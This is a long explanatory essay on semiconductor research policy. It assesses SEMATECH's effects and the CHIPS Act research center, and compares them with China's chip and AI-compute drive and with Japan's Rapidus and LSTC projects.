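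"High-Tech R&D Subsidies: Estimating the Effects of Sematech" (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) considers two explanations of SEMATECH's purpose. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, firms do too little research that also benefits their rivals, because each would rather let the others pay. A consortium commits them to paying together, so their total spending rises, and a subsidy is justified because it persuades them to join. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, firms waste money by doing the same research separately. If fourteen firms each spent $10 million testing the same machine, they would spend $140 million in total. Testing it once together would teach them as much for $10 million, so their spending would fall.

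The sharing hypothesis also predicts how much members' own research spending should fall. Suppose each dollar of SEMATECH research is worth θ dollars of a member's own research. If fourteen equal firms each contribute 1 percent of their sales and the government matches the total, the joint budget is 28 percent of one firm's sales. Each firm can then cut its own research by 28θ percent of sales without losing any knowledge. After dues, it saves 28θ − 1 percent of sales, or 1.8 percent if θ is 0.1.

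Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993, including six SEMATECH members, to compare members' and non-members' research spending as a share of sales. After controlling for each firm's usual spending, its spending in the previous year, its age and industry-wide changes, they found that membership was associated with a fall of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in that share. A fall of 1.4 points meant that members spent about $300 million a year less than they otherwise would have, which reduced the industry's research spending by 9 percent.

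They concluded that sharing explained the fall in members' spending better than commitment did. On this reading, firms were getting the same knowledge for less. But it also suggested that the subsidy was unnecessary, because firms that save money by cooperating have reason to do so without public help. If federal money had only replaced private money dollar for dollar, members' spending would have fallen by about $100 million, so a fall of $300 million would suggest that they also avoided some duplication.

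Irwin and Klenow acknowledge weaknesses in the comparison. Firms chose whether to join, and the method measures members only against non-members. If non-members raised their spending to keep up, members would appear to have cut theirs even if they had not.

Flamm and Wang found more serious problems when they reworked the data. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Irwin and Klenow had also swapped their results for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets, and had printed one estimate at a hundred times its real size. After correction, the estimated effect on research as a share of sales was a fall of 1.5 percentage points when large firms counted for more, but practically zero when all firms counted equally. Even after Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years of data, the margins of error stayed large and the estimates changed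 with the choice of firms and years. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

They also argued that such a fall cannot settle whether the subsidy was justified. Competitors that plan research together may agree to do less than they would have done while competing. A subsidy can be worthwhile even if no knowledge leaks to rivals, because an inventor rarely captures the full value of an invention to its users. And sharing can lead to more research as well as less. If two firms split the cost of the preliminary work, each may be able to justify a further project of its own that was previously too expensive. These objections are sound, and they leave Irwin and Klenow's case against the subsidy unproven, but they don't show that the subsidy was justified.

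### Did members and the public get their money's worth?

In 1992 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, said SEMATECH had demonstrated that such a consortium "can help improve a U.S. industry's technological position" while spending public money properly. Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, for about $17 million a year. Executives of other members told the auditors that the most useful work was on evaluating equipment, designing factories and controlling defects. These are the opinions of subsidized firms, but the firms agree on what helped.

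Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan calculated members' private rate of return on a sample of projects finished by April 1993. Flamm and Wang point out that the companies had never tracked their benefits systematically, so the figures that executives supplied are somewhat suspect. But the study counted a benefit as zero if a company would not put a number on it, which probably understated the return. A high private return would not by itself justify public money, because it could equally mean that the members would have paid for the projects themselves.

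John Horrigan's study of share prices offers some evidence of wider benefits. SEMATECH's technical announcements raised the value of members that made both chips and computers, such as IBM, but did little for members that mainly sold chips. Some non-members also seemed to gain. These results are consistent with SEMATECH making chips better and cheaper for everyone, and with the companies that used chips getting much of the benefit.

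Federal funding ended by mutual agreement in 1996, and the members then paid more than they had before. Flamm and Wang consider this the only certain evidence that a substantial part of the membership found SEMATECH worth the cost. The increase also shows that the members no longer needed a subsidy by then, though they may have needed one in 1987, when nobody knew if the consortium would work.

### Why the American industry recovered

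American firms overtook Japanese firms in world chip sales in 1993. Irwin and Klenow were cautious about crediting SEMATECH for this, because the dollar had fallen sharply, the trade agreement had restrained Japanese competition and microprocessors had become more important relative to memory chips. The industry's profits also began to recover in 1988, too early for SEMATECH's research to have had much effect.

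Better manufacturing was part of the recovery. Between 1986 and 1991, the share of chips that work (the yield) rose from 60 to 84 percent in the United States and from 75 to 93 percent in Japan. For the same number of chips started, a Japanese factory therefore got 25 percent more working chips than an American one in 1986, but only 11 percent more in 1991. SEMATECH worked on this problem, and Intel's claim suggests that it helped. But it was active for only about the second half of the period, and American firms were also copying Japanese quality control on their own. American yields were still lower in 1991, so superior manufacturing cannot be why American firms regained the lead.

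The move to microprocessors explains more, because these chips depend heavily on design, where American firms had stayed ahead, and the growth of the personal computer created a huge market for them. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, reports that microprocessors made up 29 percent of American chip shipments in 1995 and more than 46 percent in 2004, when DRAM made up only about 11 percent.

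Japan lost its lead in memory chips mainly to South Korea. Samsung and other Korean firms invested heavily in new factories, even in bad years, as Japanese firms had done before them. Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in the early 1990s. The trade agreement probably helped the Koreans, because it raised the price of Japanese memory chips in the late 1980s and made entering the business more profitable. The agreement helped American firms more directly in Japan, where the foreign share of the chip market reached about 20 percent at the end of 1992.

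SEMATECH's most distinctive contribution may have come later, under a plan adopted in 1992 to shorten the interval between generations of manufacturing technology from three years to two. It led the work on an industry "roadmap", in which chipmakers and suppliers agreed on what they would need, by when, and which problems could delay everyone. The next generation arrived a year ahead of the 1994 roadmap, and the industry then adopted the two-year pace. Flamm, who as a US official helped shape the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign firms, believes that this coordination helped, but adds that stronger competition pushed in the same direction. The faster pace came too late to explain how American firms regained their lead, though it may have helped them keep it.

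SEMATECH's benefits soon stopped being mainly American. It began working with foreign chipmakers in 1995 and became an international consortium in 1999. Japan's chipmakers, impressed by SEMATECH, formed their own consortium modeled on it in the mid-1990s.

### The National Semiconductor Technology Center

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for American chip research, some of it for a National Semiconductor Technology Center. The law requires the center to operate as a consortium of companies and public agencies. The Commerce Department awarded $7.4 billion to Natcast, a nonprofit created to run it. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), from the same audit agency under its present name, describes what followed.

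Natcast signed up 200 companies and academic institutions. It planned shared facilities for chip design, prototyping and research on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips. Dues-paying members, like SEMATECH's, were to get access to equipment and joint research. In August 2025 the Commerce Department canceled the award, saying Natcast's creation had violated federal law. Natcast laid off its entire staff the next month. The government recovered most of the money it had paid out but lost $64.1 million in closing costs and, by GAO's estimate, at least two years of planning.

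The department reestablished the center in April 2026 and now runs it directly. Under NIST's *Charter of the National Semiconductor Technology Center* (2026), the members are to include federal agencies, companies that receive the department's research awards and others it invites. The charter provides for an investment fund but commits no money and does not provide for dues or a shared laboratory. According to DLA Piper's *CHIPS R&D Office reshapes pathways for semiconductor R&D and investment* (2026), companies that apply for research or investment money should expect to give the government shares, royalties or some other return.

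In May 2026, Commerce officials told GAO that they had not yet engaged the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all of which are supposed to take part. GAO found no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements, and Commerce agreed to produce one. Meanwhile, Commerce has been awarding the research money to individual companies. In October it signed letters of intent with four companies for up to $389 million, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026). On November 24, NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026) announced an award of up to $38 million to a single quantum-computing firm.

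## Comparisons with China's chip drive and AI compute policy

Japan was the first country to apply the VLSI Project's design to artificial intelligence. In 1982 MITI began the Fifth Generation Computer project, which aimed to build machines that could reason from stored facts and rules. In 1983 Sakakibara reported that this and other new national projects organized research the way the VLSI association had. Unlike the VLSI Project, they were meant to produce original technology rather than catch up with foreign firms.

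The Fifth Generation project lacked two conditions that Sakakibara thought had helped the VLSI Project. The VLSI researchers knew they had to match IBM's Future System, and by what date. They also started when the industry already had many ideas to test systematically, which suits a large group better than searching for a new idea. The Fifth Generation researchers had no leader to follow and had to guess what AI would need.

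They bet that general-purpose computers would always be too slow for AI. According to MIT Technology Review's account of Callon's *Divided Sun*, American AI researchers thought so too, and companies such as Symbolics were selling specialized AI computers at a profit in the early 1980s. A couple of years later, Apollo and Sun brought out general-purpose workstations that were cheap to maintain and easy to program, and these quickly gained market share. The Japanese companies wanted to move their research to these machines, but MITI's officials kept to the original plan. Callon attributes this to politics. The finance ministry and the taxpayers wanted to see hardware for their money, and futuristic research was less likely to annoy the United States than work on products Japan might soon export.

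Neither the VLSI Project's electron-beam lithography nor the specialized AI computers succeeded as planned. The lithography machines were still useful for making masks, but the AI computers had no similar second use.

### Public money in Japan and China

METI compared the VLSI Project with China's chip program in its 2018 white paper. It estimated that government subsidies to the five Japanese firms and their association were at most 0.3 to 0.5 percent of sales from 1973 to 1984. For Chinese chip firms, the figure was 1.3 to 4.1 percent from 2009 to 2017, averaging 2.5 percent. METI added that the five Japanese firms earned a return on assets of more than 6 percent after the project, unlike Chinese chip firms in recent years.

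The Japanese figure is rough. Accounting rules did not require the firms to report subsidies, so METI used their "miscellaneous income", which can include other money and would then make the subsidies look too large. A bigger problem is that METI divided by the firms' total sales, which makes the subsidies look too small next to China's. The Japanese firms were huge companies that sold everything from televisions to power equipment, while the Chinese companies were in the chip business.

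A fairer comparison uses Sigurdson's estimate that the project added research funds equal to 3 to 4 percent of the industry's chip sales in 1976 and 1977. If the state paid 39 percent of that, as it did over the whole project, its contribution was 1.2 to 1.6 percent of chip sales, close to the bottom of the Chinese range.

However, METI's Chinese figure leaves out the largest form of support. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, buys shares in chip firms. Its first phase had 138.7 billion yuan ($20.6 billion), its second, in 2019, had about 204 billion yuan, and its third, in 2024, had 344 billion yuan, for a total of about $100 billion. The VLSI Project received about $130 million in public money, or perhaps $650 million at today's prices, so the Big Fund is roughly 150 times as large. METI put the budgets of local governments' chip funds at another 333 billion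 yuan in 2017.

The VLSI Project paid for research, while Japan's government mostly left the member firms to build factories with their own profits and bank loans. China's Big Fund puts much of its money into factories, and the state may get some of it back when the fund sells its shares. China's results have been mixed so far. The "Made in China 2025" plan aimed for 70 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2025. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor push* describes China's progress as remarkable but puts the country at least a decade behind the world's leaders.

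### Huawei as coordinator

Since the late 2010s, Huawei, China's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, has done much of the work of bringing Chinese firms together. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret government program to build advanced lithography machines, in which Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei is also investing in lithography suppliers and helping get their machines into chip factories, including those of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

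Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that Huawei has "a project management role" and that a prototype alone achieves nothing. A factory that installs an unproven machine risks spoiling its own output, so it has little reason to be the first to use one. This problem was smaller in Japan because the five firms that helped specify the new equipment were also its future customers.

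Huawei is a less neutral coordinator than MITI was. It designs chips, tests the new machines on its own production lines and sells the phones and computers that contain the chips. The VLSI association worried even about favoring NEC, its landlord. A Chinese firm that shares its know-how with Huawei takes a much greater risk than the Japanese firms did.

The secrecy also hinders cooperation. Reuters' sources said that recruits to the lithography project work under false names and that Huawei keeps its teams isolated from one another. The joint laboratory in Kawasaki encouraged its teams to talk to each other. China has reasons for secrecy that Japan did not, but secrecy prevents some of the spillovers between firms that are the main argument for joint research.

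### CXMT and the memory market

DRAM is where China has come closest to repeating Japan's success. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) had 9 percent of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5 percent a year earlier, according to Park (박, 2026), in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* ("China's CXMT Takes 9% of DRAM Market in Third Quarter"). CXMT ranked fourth, behind Samsung with 38 percent, SK Hynix with 29 and Micron with 21.

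A memory shortage helped CXMT. Demand from AI data centers raised DRAM revenue by 369 percent in a year, while the amount of memory sold in the quarter rose by only about 4 percent. CXMT's gross margin, the share of its revenue left after production costs, reached almost 90 percent. Japanese firms had a similar opportunity in the late 1970s, when American producers could not make enough 16K chips.

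Wang (2026) reports in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* that CXMT is using its profits to expand into high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside AI processors. It can also raise private money. About a week after its stock market debut, investors valued it at 3.68 trillion yuan ($545 billion), according to Chen (2026) in *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier*.

But the Japanese firms had caught up with the leaders by the 64K generation and then passed them, while CXMT is still behind in the most valuable products. Counterpoint Research, the source of Park's figures, thinks CXMT's share may fall as Samsung and SK Hynix sell more HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory. CXMT's share had already slipped from 10 percent in the second quarter.

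### Lithography under export controls

The VLSI Project could freely buy American equipment, and spent perhaps a quarter to a third of its money on it. Japan also spread foreign technology quickly among its firms. *Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025) reports that when a foreign firm licensed its technology in Japan, MITI made it offer the same license to every Japanese firm that asked.

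China cannot do this with the most advanced machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers (millionths of a millimeter). Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block their sale to China, and ASML told Reuters it has never sold one there. In 2022 the United States greatly widened its own export controls. The restrictions now also cover some deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of 193 nanometers.

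Chinese firms have made more progress with DUV. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that they have begun producing immersion machines, which print finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. The Financial Times reports that the machine SMIC and Huawei are testing has lenses from the German firm Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

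A team that includes former ASML engineers finished a prototype EUV lithography machine in Shenzhen in early 2025. Reuters' sources said it produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, though it had no finished machine to copy.

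In October 2026 the startup Langdao Silex showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). Commercial machines need 250 watts or more. Experts interviewed by Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubt that China can build a viable machine within ten years. They suspect such announcements are meant partly to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless and partly to show results to the state bodies that fund the research.

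One view is that the controls keep China from following Japan's path. Sources with inside knowledge of the Chinese program told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed it for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. In 2023, China Daily argued that Washington had used trade pressure to contain Japan's technological rise and was now treating China's chip industry just as unreasonably. But the American measures against Japan came in 1986 and 1987, after Japanese firms had caught up, and concerned prices and market access, whereas China faced controls on equipment while it was still behind.

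The other view is that export controls give Chinese firms a shared threat, as IBM once did for Japanese firms. This is an inference from Callon's explanation of why the VLSI Project's members cooperated, and some evidence supports it. A chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to test an unproven Chinese machine, and Huawei began organizing suppliers after the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2019.

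The two views are compatible, since controls can make firms more willing to cooperate while taking away the tools they would learn from. The loss of tools seems to be the stronger effect in lithography so far. The Shenzhen team salvages parts from old ASML machines and, according to Reuters' sources, uses restricted components from Nikon and Canon, which built experimental equipment for the VLSI Project. Like Japan, China is learning from foreign equipment, but it has to rely on secondhand machines and parts.

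### Computing power for AI

METI's comparison is about chipmaking, and Callon's is about research programs. Neither covers compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, so applying the VLSI Project's lessons to compute policy is a further inference, which holds for one kind of policy but not another.

Any number of firms can use the same research on how to make chips. If five firms jointly find out why silicon wafers warp, each has the whole answer, whereas five AI companies sharing 100,000 chips get only 20,000 each on average. Pooling chips can reduce idle time, but it does not avoid duplicated work the way joint research does. The VLSI Project is therefore a possible model for developing better AI chips, but it is of little use in deciding how to divide up scarce ones.

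China subsidizes the use of compute as well as the making of chips. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that at least 17 Chinese cities had promised AI startups vouchers to pay for time in data centers. In 2025 it reported that some provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. The vouchers mainly affect who gets compute. The electricity discounts are a closer parallel to Japan's experience because they also create customers for domestic chipmakers. Orders from calculator makers and the telephone company NTT helped Japan's chipmakers at least as much as the joint laboratory did.

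Chinese AI companies have also rented access to chips they could not import from Nvidia, the American market leader, by using data centers in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule threatens this rented access, which is the nearest equivalent for Chinese AI developers to Japan's purchases of American equipment.

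Chinese models are currently slightly behind American ones, though the gap depends on the task. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity for models whose weights anyone can download, the best of which were Chinese.

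These results do not show how well Chinese companies would do with Chinese chips alone, because those companies had access to Nvidia chips abroad. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published by The Business Times in November 2026, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. With yearly releases, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, so Moonshot would on average be another three months behind the leaders even if each new model were as close to them at release as before.

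### Rapidus and LSTC

Japan kept forming chip consortia after the VLSI Project, and Fujimura lists at least ten, but they did not stop the decline of its chip industry. According to Suzuki's *The Japanese Semiconductor Renaissance* (2025), Japan's share of the world chip market fell from half in the 1980s to less than 10 percent. Suzuki blames companies that insisted on doing everything from design to packaging themselves, and says joint projects failed because rivals hid what they knew and did not send their best engineers. Tarui had avoided the staffing problem in Kawasaki by choosing his researchers himself.

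Japan's government has returned to chip policy on a much larger scale. It spent ¥3.9 trillion on the industry in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, according to AMRO, a research organization that monitors Asian economies. Part of the money went to factories in Kumamoto led by TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, which are meant to secure Japan's supply of ordinary chips. Rapidus, a company founded in 2022, has the more ambitious aim of making 2-nanometer chips, the most advanced now in production. Akabane (2026), in *Japan's Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry*, calls the aim behind such projects "strategic indispensability", meaning that other countries should need Japan's technology enough to give Japan influence and security.

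The Leading-edge Semiconductor Technology Center (LSTC), also founded in 2022, is closer to the VLSI Project in form. Like the VLSI association, it is a technology research association, and it runs two state-funded projects, one on manufacturing beyond 2 nanometers and one on chips for running AI outside data centers. But most of its 18 members are universities and public institutes, and Rapidus is the only member set up to manufacture advanced chips. LSTC therefore avoids the VLSI Project's hardest problem, getting competitors to talk to each other, but it also lacks a group of strong manufacturers ready to use the results.

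Rapidus has to become such a manufacturer almost from nothing. Suzuki writes that Japan's own most advanced factories made only 40-nanometer chips, so the company depends on IBM for technology and training. It also depends on the state, which by early 2025 had promised it ¥920 billion in subsidies. Its eight corporate shareholders, including Toyota, Sony and NTT, had put in ¥7.3 billion, less than 1 percent as much. By contrast, the five firms in the VLSI Project paid 61 percent of that project's cost. State support for Rapidus has since reached $15 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026) ("Rapidus Delays Advanced Chips as AI Raises Customers' Demands").

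Rapidus's technical results are uneven. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) found that by July the company had EUV lithography running, a 2-nanometer prototype and 60 potential customers, but no one had committed to a large order. In November, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company's transistors worked but that it was having trouble combining them into SRAM, the fast memory built into processors. Almost every advanced processor needs SRAM, so this is a serious obstacle.

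On December 3, 2026, Rapidus postponed its high-performance chips for AI data centers until at least the fiscal year that begins in April 2028. According to Faisal (2026), in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, customers kept asking for more, which delayed the design kit they need to fit their chips to Rapidus's process. Simpler chips for cars and robots are still due between October 2027 and March 2028. TSMC has been making 2-nanometer chips for Apple in volume since the summer of 2026, according to a December 4 Global Times article citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Even if Rapidus meets the new schedule, its AI chips will come more than a year and a half later.
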